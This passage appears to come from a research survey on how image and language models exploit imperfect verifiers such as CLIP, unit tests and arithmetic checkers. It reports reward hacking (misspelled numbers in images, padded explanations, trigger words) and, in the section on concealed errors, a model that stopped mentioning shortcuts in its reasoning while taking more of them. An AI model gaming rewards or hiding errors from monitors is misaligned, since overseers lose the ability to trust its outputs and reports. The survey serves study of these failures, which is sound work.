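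These experiments show that a policy can quickly learn to exploit CLIP, but not that every policy will. The captioners were small, and none of the training objectives included a KL penalty. The multimodal model that Ouali and colleagues trained on captions ranked by CLIP didn't collapse, and it mentioned fewer imaginary objects. It learned from a fixed set of caption pairs of similar length, so it couldn't raise its score by writing ever longer lists or finding new exploits during training.

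Since 2025, much of the work on captioning has moved to other rewards. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) lists several, including how well a generator can redraw the picture from the caption and how well a model can answer questions about the picture from the caption alone. According to *CCCaption* (2026), researchers adopted question answering partly to stop captioners from exploiting multimodal models that act as judges. *CCCaption* also says that captioners trained with reinforcement learning still tend to be wordy and to hallucinate. That could be a milder form of the same problem, but the remark is about the field in general and doesn't show which reward is responsible.

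### Numbers written into pictures

The best-known exploit by an image generator comes from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a training method called DDPO and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

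The verifier combined the multimodal model LLaVA with a text-similarity measure called BERTScore. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was high if the description covered the content of the prompt. When the prompt asked for six turtles, the generator could get a high reward by drawing exactly six or by putting something else in the picture that led LLaVA to describe six turtles, and misspelled text was apparently enough.

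This is a clear example, but it doesn't show how common the problem is, because Black and colleagues published pictures but no rates. The same method also produced real improvements. After training on prompts about animals doing human activities, the generator drew scenes it had never managed before, such as a dolphin riding a bike.

A second experiment suggests that counting prompts may be unusually easy to over-optimise. Black and colleagues used the preference model ImageReward to train a generator on four prompts. Within 25,000 scored images, a separate aesthetic score began to fall for "four wolves in the park", but not for the prompts about colour, location or a combination of two animals. But the aesthetic score doesn't measure whether the number of wolves was wrong, and one prompt of each kind is very little evidence.

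The turtle trick would very likely work on CLIP, because CLIP responds strongly to printed words. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues searched for text in the two-billion-image version of LAION and found it in 55% of the images. In a third of all images, at least one word of the caption was also printed in the picture. An encoder can often match such a caption to its image from the printed words alone.

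To measure the text's effect on the score, they erased it from the images and filled in the gaps. As a control, they also erased areas whose shapes they copied from the text in other images. The table gives the small CLIP's average cosine similarity between image and caption.

| Images with text | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.336 |
| Other areas erased | 0.326 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |

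Erasing the text lowered the cosine by about 0.03 more than erasing other areas did, which is a large difference because CLIP's cosines fall in a narrow range. For comparison, the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained on CLIP-S gained only 0.04 in cosine (0.10 in CLIP-S), and its grammar was ruined in the process.

The figure of 0.03 may be too high for images in general. LAION contains only pairs with a CLIP cosine of at least 0.28, so some images probably got in only because the text in them matched the caption. The figure could also be too low for a generator, which can print the prompt in the image, whereas only 28% of the caption's words appeared in the LAION images with text.

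Lin and colleagues also trained new encoders to find out where the bias comes from. An encoder trained on three million random LAION pairs classified 20% of ImageNet photos correctly. Accuracy was about 1% for an encoder trained on pairs in which every word of the caption was printed in the image, although encoders trained on this kind of data became good at spotting text. So contrastive training can teach an encoder to read but very little about objects.

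Still, a generator trained on CLIP won't necessarily learn to write the number into the picture. Luo and colleagues' generator got better at counting on GenEval, where printed number words wouldn't have fooled the object detector. The turtle case is evidence about LLaVA, while the same exploit against a bare contrastive encoder is a well-founded prediction.

### Image rewards and visible defects

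Hong and colleagues, whose pairs of clean and defective images appeared earlier as an example of selection error, ran the broadest study of exploitation in image generators. They trained Janus-Pro, a multimodal model that can generate images, for about 3,000 steps with different rewards: the CLIP-based HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a combination of the two, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. None of the runs used plain CLIP.

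Each reward mainly improved the measures that resembled it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for drawing the right objects. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the opposite. HPS produced garish, oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle.

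Under every reward, the pictures also had defects such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a shared weakness: none of the rewards reliably detects such defects. In 149 of their 202 image pairs, ORM gave the clean and the defective image the same score. Of the existing models they tested, ImageReward had the lowest selection error, 0.32.

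ArtifactReward is an additional reward built to catch these defects. Its score is the probability that the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigns to "no" when prompted with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward had a selection error of 0.20 on the pairs.

Adding it to training made the pictures more realistic in every run. The table gives the average realism score, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4o assigned on the WISE benchmark. The two sizes of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

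| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

These results are stronger evidence for ArtifactReward than for the claim that the other rewards made pictures less realistic. Even without ArtifactReward, every reward made the small model's pictures more realistic than they were before training. For the large model, HPS and Grounding DINO lowered realism, while ORM and the combination raised it slightly. Two of the eight runs therefore show exploitation serious enough to reduce realism overall.

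The oversaturated colours are a good example of an exploited error. HPS gives higher scores to vivid pictures, and training on it made such pictures more common. ArtifactReward seems to counteract this. When Hong and colleagues added it to HPS, the small model's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour.

The duplicated limbs are harder to classify. Hong and colleagues call them reward hacking, but HPS was close to chance on the image pairs, which suggests that its scores are insensitive to defects more than biased towards them. In the paper's training curves, the existing rewards didn't meaningfully raise the ArtifactReward score. One would expect this if the generator already made these mistakes before training and the rewards didn't correct them. The errors would then be inherited, and a developer would need a different fix, because weakening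 the optimisation wouldn't remove them.

### Which of the four families have a documented exploit

**Word order** is the error with the strongest evidence of exploitation. Two research groups have found captioners exploiting CLIP's weak sensitivity to it. These captioners produced lists, repetition and broken sentences, but none of the captioning experiments counted how often they confused who was doing what to whom. The nearest evidence is a human test by Cho and colleagues. When people judged only the relations between objects, the captioner trained with the grammar score did about as well as the likelihood-trained one (45% to 44%).

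The only clear exploit involving **number** is the turtle example, and the verifier there wasn't a contrastive encoder. The evidence from captioning is only anecdotal. For a photo that people described as showing a single elephant, Cho's captioner trained on CLIP-S wrote "two adult adult and baby elephant". But the captioner trained on CIDEr also described two elephants, so the CLIP reward may not have caused the error.

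**Attribute binding** has no documented exploit. In the same human test, people preferred the captioner with the grammar score to the likelihood-trained one on attributes by 57% to 37%, its largest lead over that model. They may have preferred it for mentioning more attributes, whether or not each one belonged to the right object. The most likely exploit, suggested by Sbrolli and colleagues' test, is that a captioner repeats an object or a colour and leaves something else out.

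There is also no documented case of a model exploiting CLIP's errors on negation, although CLIP's preference for false captions is strongest there. An image generator could learn to draw what its prompts exclude, but only if its training prompts contained negations. GenEval wouldn't detect this change, because none of the six skills it tests involves leaving something out.

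## The case that errors the verifier misses remain and go unseen

A policy can also keep its errors without exploiting the verifier. Training removes the mistakes that the verifier penalises and does little about the rest, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the verifier can't detect. Every figure computed with the verifier still improves, and a developer who relies on those figures may think the policy is nearly free of errors when it has only stopped making the ones that lower its score.

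Testing whether errors the verifier misses remain and go unseen requires an answer key that the verifier doesn't have. Mathematics problems have answer keys, so the best measurements come from language models that solve these problems.

### Grading without the answer key

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a popular way to save money in which a small language model, the student, answers every question and a verifier reads each answer. Accepted answers go to the user. If the verifier rejects an answer, a teacher model writes a replacement, and the student later trains on these replacements so that it needs the teacher less often.

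The verifier received the question and the student's working but not the correct answer. Rajput and colleagues used the answer key only to count errors, so they could compare the verifier's estimate of the error rate with the true rate.

Rajput and colleagues first tested a fixed verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on untrained student models of different sizes. On grade-school problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest students, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to rank. Rajput and colleagues think stronger students make subtler mistakes. Strong students may also fail mainly on hard questions, which the verifier can't solve either.

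*Variation in Verification* (2025) found the same trend with 15 text generators, whatever the wording of the verifier's instructions. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generators got stronger. But both experiments compared different models, and a single model that improves during training might not follow the same pattern.

Rajput and colleagues then trained a student with 7 billion parameters on the teacher's replacements. The verifier's estimate of the error in the answers that reached the user stayed near 3% throughout, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. The true error of an untrained copy of the student stayed near 13%. The estimate is low largely because the verifier has already accepted most of these answers and will accept them again.

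The true error rose because training made the student worse. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a developer who relies on the verifier can miss serious damage. It does not support the claim that training removes the errors the verifier detects, because training did not remove them in this experiment.

### The error floor

If training did work as intended, Rajput and colleagues predict that errors would fall to a floor above zero. Let $q$ be the student's initial error rate and $a$ the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. A fraction $qa$ of all answers are then wrong but accepted, and the student never gets a correction for them:

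$$\text{error floor} \approx q \times a$$

On hard competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter student got 39% of the answers wrong, and GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong ones. If training removed every mistake the verifier rejects and no others, about 16% of the answers (0.39 × 0.42) would still be wrong. The table shows this case for 100 answers.

| Rejected mistakes removed | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | All wrong answers | Accepted share of wrong answers |
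|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 16.4 | 39.0 | 42% |
| Half | 11.3 | 16.4 | 27.7 | 59% |
| All | 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 100% |

By the last row, the verifier rejects no wrong answers at all, yet the student is still wrong about one time in six.

This assumes that learning from one mistake never helps with another, which is too pessimistic. A student that learns to handle fractions better will probably also fix some fraction mistakes that the verifier had accepted. If each correction of a rejected mistake also removes γ accepted ones on average, the floor becomes

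$$qa - \gamma\,q(1-a)$$

Rajput and colleagues estimated γ in a simulation with a simple classifier and a verifier that accepted everything in one region of the inputs. The basic formula predicted a floor of 33%, but the error fell to 25%, which gives a γ of about 0.83. The verifier's estimate of the error was under 5%.

The floor is very sensitive to γ. With the values 0.39 and 0.42, a γ of 0.83 would remove it, because 0.83 × 22.6 is more than 16.4. There is no reason to expect the same γ in a language model, so 16% is better read as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

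Rajput and colleagues never observed the floor in a real language model. They tried teachers from the student's own model family and from another, and every teacher made the student worse. They ran each training experiment with only one random seed. Another seed could easily change how far the true error rises, but it probably wouldn't close a gap as large as 3% to 14%.

### When training uses a reward

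Training on a teacher's corrections ignores the mistakes that the verifier accepts. Training on a reward reinforces them, so the floor could be higher. When training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with the same reward get multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was. If a captioner writes the correct caption three times as often as the swapped one, and the verifier scores them equally, it will still do so after training. An inherited error is therefore what one should expect from an indifferent verifier.

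The same formula shows why such an error can become somewhat more common. Suppose that for every question, 61% of the policy's answers are right, 16.4% are wrong but accepted, and 22.6% are wrong and rejected. Suppose also that accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, the verifier accepts every right answer, and the penalty is weak. Training then almost eliminates the rejected answers, and the shares of the other two kinds grow in proportion. Wrong but accepted answers rise from 16.4% of the total to 16.4 / 77.4, or about 21%.

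The policy's total error still falls from 39% to 21%, but its average reward rises from 0.77 to almost 1, which suggests that it is nearly perfect. The share of missed errors also stops growing once the rejected answers are gone. If the verifier instead preferred a mistake to the correct answer, the mistake would keep displacing correct answers.

An experiment with programs fits this view fairly well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports on a language model trained with unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. Contrary to the prediction, the amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 training steps. The model apparently neither exploited the errors nor got rid of them.

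### The mix of errors in a generator trained on CLIP

Hidden errors are harder to count in images, because there is no reference answer to check an image against. Verifiers whose verdicts are easy to obtain seem to be a problem in other visual tasks too. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and concluded that the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less can be learned about the task from a high score. This is a judgement about kinds of verifiers rather than a measured correlation, but a CLIP score is clearly among the easier verdicts to obtain.

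The generator that Luo and colleagues trained on CLIP's score provides better evidence, because GenEval's object detector checks its pictures independently. If we again assume that the generator drew both objects as often for the colour prompts as for other two-object prompts, its pictures for the colour prompts divide as follows.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 59% |
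| At least one object missing | 48% | 10% |
| Both objects present, colours wrong | 24% | 31% |

By this estimate, wrong colours rose from a third of all failures to about three quarters. We would expect this shift if the argument is right, because CLIP detects missing objects well but swapped colours poorly.

Many more of the generator's pictures now contained two objects, which gave it more chances to get the colours wrong, even though it hadn't got worse at colours. A developer who tracked only the average CLIP score would see the gain from the extra objects and probably miss most of the remaining colour errors.

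The measurement problem also arises when the developer uses a second metric built on a similar encoder, such as CLIP retrieval for a captioner trained on CLIP-S.

### Errors shared through a common image encoder

The lowest error rate that training can reach depends on how often the verifier accepts this policy's mistakes, which may be much more often than its results on a general benchmark suggest. In an invented example, a captioner is wrong about which way an animal faces in 20% of photos, and the verifier can't tell the direction in 30%. If the two failures are independent, the captioner makes a mistake that the verifier can't detect in 6% of photos. If the verifier fails on every photo that the captioner gets wrong, the figure is 20%, and training can't correct any of these mistakes.

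A policy that grades itself is the extreme case. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained on its own majority vote, where an answer earned the reward if it agreed with most of the model's other answers. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

With images, a policy and its verifier can share an encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) reports that most open multimodal models of the time connected a ready-made CLIP image encoder to a language model through a small adapter. In the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained on CLIP-S, CLIP both encoded the photo and scored the caption. Image generators can share a text encoder with the verifier, since early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's to encode the prompt.

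*Eyes Wide Shut?* used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, to find images that CLIP confuses. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The images in such a pair evidently differ in a way that changes DINOv2's vectors but has little effect on CLIP's. The researchers then looked for the difference themselves and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test has 150 pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

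People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. In late 2023, GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. The other models, including LLaVA-1.5, scored below 25%, as happens when a model tends to give the same answer for both images. These models are old, so their scores are poor evidence of current models' visual ability.

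If two images have a CLIP cosine of 0.95, their cosines with a caption can in principle differ by up to 0.32, which is most of the range that CLIP uses. The researchers therefore also tested the encoders directly, by having them match two images with two short descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs the encoders matched correctly. Independent guesses would again get 25%.

| Difference between the images | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP |
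|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Position and context | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Number | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine types | 19.3 | 37.8 |

Each type has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points. Still, the scores are low for position and number, where these encoders also did badly on larger tests. SigLIP is better than CLIP on average, but it would be a weak verifier for most of these differences.

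Multimodal models with a CLIP encoder tended to fail on the same types of difference as CLIP. LLaVA-1.5's and InstructBLIP's scores across the nine types each had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's. *Eyes Wide Shut?* treats this as a sign that these models inherit weaknesses from CLIP. But with nine data points, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation could also arise because some differences are hard for every model.

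An experiment with LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, is more convincing because it changed the encoder. LLaVA got 5.5% of the pairs right with CLIP alone and 16.7% when the researchers interleaved CLIP's features with DINOv2's, and it followed instructions about as well as before. Higher image resolution made almost no difference. The test is biased towards DINOv2 because the researchers had chosen pairs that DINOv2 separates well. Even so, some of LLaVA's errors must have come from its encoder. The score was still far below the human level, so replacing the encoder wouldn't have fixed all the errors.

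A verifier and a model that share an image encoder don't necessarily make the same errors. A CLIP verifier uses a single vector for the image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of vectors for different parts of it. Koishigarina and colleagues found that even the single vector contains information about colours that the cosine similarity hardly reflects. A multimodal model could learn to use such information, and would then have more information about the picture than its verifier's score captures.

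Training can also help when the captioner and its verifier both depend on CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned about half as many objects that weren't in the image after Ouali and colleagues trained it on captions ranked by CLIP. CLIP recognises objects well, so these errors were relatively easy for it to catch. A better test of shared errors would be to train the same captioner against its own encoder and against an unrelated one of similar accuracy, then compare how many mistakes the two versions make about position and number.

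### Unmeasured and concealed errors

The errors described so far are hidden only because nobody has measured them. Anyone who compares the captioner's captions with the photos can see that it confuses left and right. A policy can also learn to conceal an error by removing the signs that would let someone notice it. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If training penalises the signs of an error more effectively than the error itself, outputs without those signs become more common.

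Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google, separate from any released model. A penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

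Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If this share and the 26% increase count the same shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from a single small run. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

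The distinction affects which checks a developer can trust. At the start of Google's run, someone reading the model's reasoning could have found almost nine in ten shortcuts. By the end, they would have missed more than a third, because training had changed the reasoning. An unmeasured error is easier to deal with, because a new check will find it if it tests for the right thing.

The experiments on captioners and image generators described so far provide no comparable case. Most of these models don't write out their reasoning, so there is no written account of their errors for training to suppress. The nearest parallel is Cho and colleagues' grammar score, which made obviously broken captions fluent. Fluency could make a false detail harder to notice, but Cho and colleagues didn't measure whether false details became more common, so their result isn't evidence of concealment.

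The risk is more direct for a multimodal model that reasons in words before it writes a caption. Suppose it writes "the red shirt may belong to the other person" and then chooses one version for the caption. If the verifier scores the reasoning together with the caption, that remark could lower the score because it adds words that don't describe the picture. Training would then discourage the model from expressing doubt, even if it still confused the shirts just as often.

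## Which verifier errors a model can learn from

Training might make an error such as swapped colours rarer, make it more common, or leave its frequency unchanged. The three views differ mainly on which outcome to expect. The outcome depends on how the verifier scores the wrong outputs compared with the right ones in the same group. A group of four images is enough to show all three outcomes.

### Four images for one prompt

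Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere", and two of the generator's four images have the colours swapped. The scores below are invented, and the advantages follow from GRPO's formula.

| Case | Score of correct images | Score of swapped images | Advantage of correct images | Advantage of swapped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct images score higher | 0.31 | 0.30 | +1 | −1 |
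| Swapped images are sharper | 0.30 | 0.31 | −1 | +1 |

When all four scores are equal, the group gives the generator no training signal. When the correct images score higher, the mean is 0.305 and the standard deviation is 0.005. Each correct image is then one standard deviation above the mean, so training makes similar images more likely. In the last row, the encoder's scores don't depend on how the colours are arranged, but sharper images score slightly higher, and the swapped images happen to be sharper. The swapped images are now above the mean and the correct ones below it, so training makes the generator more likely to swap the colours.

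As in the earlier example with captions, the size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages, whether the gap comes from the colours or from the sharpness. If the correct images score 0.3100 and the swapped ones 0.3099, the advantages are still +1 and −1. *Pref-GRPO* derives the general rule that, for given differences from the group's mean, the size of the update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. This amplifies differences most in the groups with the most similar scores, where noise is most likely to decide the order.

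Gaps of about 0.01 are realistic, at least for captions. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the small CLIP's scores for 22,000 pairs of captions, each pairing an image's real caption with an altered version. The median cosine was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. The two scores differed by 0.008 or more in only a quarter of the pairs. In 43% they were identical, because the captions averaged 150 words and the change came after the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is the most CLIP can read. A captioner that writes such long descriptions could make mistakes near the end without losing any reward.

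To keep such small gaps from counting as much as large ones, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, stop dividing by the group's standard deviation and make large differences count disproportionately. If $\Delta r$ is an output's difference from the group's mean, its advantage becomes

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

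before a rescaling over the whole batch. With γ set to 1 for illustration, a difference 100 times smaller counts 10,000 times less. After training the generator FLUX.1 Dev, they got a GenEval score of 0.67 with this formula and 0.54 with the ordinary one. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51.

This helps when small gaps are mostly noise, but if sharpness makes a large difference to the score, the formula amplifies the mistake. *Pref-GRPO* has a similar limit. It replaces each image's score with the share of the other images that it beats in pairwise comparisons, so sharp images still score higher if the judge favours them.

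One group with the wrong sign does little damage. If sharpness is unrelated to the colours, correct and swapped images benefit from it equally often. Over many groups, the generator learns to draw sharper images, and the colours get neither better nor worse. The colours get worse only if the swapped images tend to be sharper. So the harm depends on how often the feature the verifier rewards occurs together with real mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from arithmetic.

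### Errors added to an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add an error of their choice to the checker and still measure the true score at every step.

Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were trained for 500 steps with four attempts per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions.

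| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of the wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of the right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
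| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. One is a *delay*, in which the model learns more slowly but ends up at nearly the same level. Random errors mostly had this effect, as in the work on noisy rewards described earlier. However, when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still well short of that level after 500 steps. Rejecting one format also caused only a delay, because the models stopped using that format.

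In a *plateau*, the model improves at first and then stops. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every wrong answer. Nearly all the answers in a group then scored the same, so the model could learn little more from them.

In a *collapse*, the true score falls during training, here almost to zero. The two trigger words give the most informative comparison, because both checkers have the same kind of flaw. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly did the sum correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a computer program, followed by an invented result. In a published example, it gives −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. So each model learned the whole way of answering that went with its trigger word, as well as the word itself.

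The checker's initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker initially made fewer errors than the symmetric version, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance apparently trains the model to give answers that are too high or too low.

### Frequency and conditional advantage

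Two numbers from the start of training predict the harm better. One is how often the trigger appears in the model's outputs. The other is its *conditional advantage*, which measures whether outputs with the trigger are better or worse than average by the true score:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that output $i$ would get from a perfect verifier. In the four-image example, a perfect verifier gives the correct images an advantage of +1 and the swapped ones −1. The conditional advantage of sharpness is therefore −1 if both sharp images are swapped and 0 if only one is.

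Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
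| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that go with good answers tend to cause a plateau, whether they are common or rare. Common phrases that go with bad answers cause a collapse. With the phrase "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases that go with bad answers do almost no harm, because the model learns to answer correctly without them and stops using them.

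Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira's team names the two factors but doesn't multiply them, and the four phrases don't fit a simple product. In the order of the table, the products are about +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017. The best result goes with a slightly negative product and the worst with the most negative one. It is safer to consider separately whether the model makes the error often enough for training to reinforce it and whether the error comes with bad outputs.

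An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw in its checker had no effect. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned the task almost normally. This is a bit surprising, because a 50% chance of reward is higher than the roughly 20% of sums the models got right at first. When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. A contrastive encoder's preferences are rarely as consistent as an injected rule, so many of them may be too weak to cause a collapse.

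The three outcomes also appeared with other random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. The main limitation is that the errors were artificial and most of the checkers had only one, whereas CLIP has many errors that vary with the picture.

### Measuring the verifier before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict from the verifier alone how much damage there would be. Their task also has an exact answer. A set of rules allows or blocks a request, such as an attempt to send an email, based on ten features like the user's role and whether the data includes passwords. A 4-billion-parameter language model then explains the decision in a few sentences. A program works out which features determined the decision, and the true score is highest for an explanation that cites exactly those.

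The researchers gave each verifier prepared explanations, some accurate, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. They measured the selection error and the *signed gap*, which is the verifier's average score minus the true average. They call a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

They then trained the model against seven kinds of flawed verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before training and reached an average of 0.871 with an exact verifier. In the table, damage is how far below 0.871 the model ended, with two values where there were two runs.

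| What the flawed verifier does | Selection error | Signed gap | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Checks that no necessary feature is missing | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.18 |
| Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
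| Uses a rule book with one rule missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.03, 0.07 |

The model most clearly exploited the verifier that checks whether an explanation cites enough features. An explanation that cites every feature always cites enough, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. By the end of training, it cited about eight features on average, compared with about four under the exact verifier. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, below its starting value.

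Merging similar features did little harm. A verifier that merges them doesn't distinguish, for instance, between explanations that blame passwords and ones that blame personal data, but it still ranks most explanations correctly, and a group-relative update depends mostly on that ranking. However, one of the two runs ended 0.065 below the average for exact verifiers, slightly more than the 0.05 that Arunkumar and colleagues counted as harmless.

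The verifier that checks only for "allow" or "block" gave almost every explanation the same score, because almost every explanation contained the right word. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps had tied scores and did not change the model. CLIP's scores rarely tie exactly, except when two long captions differ only after the cut-off. When CLIP can't distinguish better captions from worse ones, a policy trained on it would therefore usually be pushed in a random direction, and GRPO would make that push as strong as one based on a real difference in quality.

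### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \times s \times u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the scores weren't all tied. They found a β of 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and concluded that optimism does more than twice as much damage for the same amount of misranking. They measured the selection errors in the table after these runs had finished, so the fit isn't a prediction.

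The difference in β also means less than it seems to, since random misreading had about the same selection error as the two verifiers that encouraged padding and did about as much damage. The padding verifiers have a higher β only because a third to a half of their training steps had tied scores, which lowers $u$.

The replication is better evidence that the kind of error matters. The researchers rewrote their training program for different software and hardware and repeated the experiment in several set-ups. In the one closest to the original, the check for enough features lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093, and the check for missing features lowered it by 0.122. Random misreading at 15% lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012, despite its similar selection error.

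The padding also reappeared. Damage from the check for enough features was positive in all ten replication runs and clearly positive in seven. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original, and the β values fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Arunkumar and colleagues found that neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision of the weights explained the difference. An attempt with a larger model ran out of memory.

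For a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was only 0.017 at first but rose to 0.087 after more preliminary training on the task. Perhaps a policy needs some skill before it can exploit a verifier, in which case a trial run with a weak policy could miss the problem. However, the two figures are within each other's margin of error.

All this supports using selection error to spot dangerous verifiers, but not to forecast how much harm they will do.

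### Auditing a contrastive encoder

The same audit would work for CLIP, except that the signed gap has no clear meaning for a cosine, which isn't on the same scale as a human rating. Under GRPO, the gap alone can't affect training, because adding 0.3 to every score could turn a pessimistic verifier into an optimistic one without changing any advantage. The effect on training depends on which outputs score too high compared with the others in their group, and whether the policy can produce more of them.

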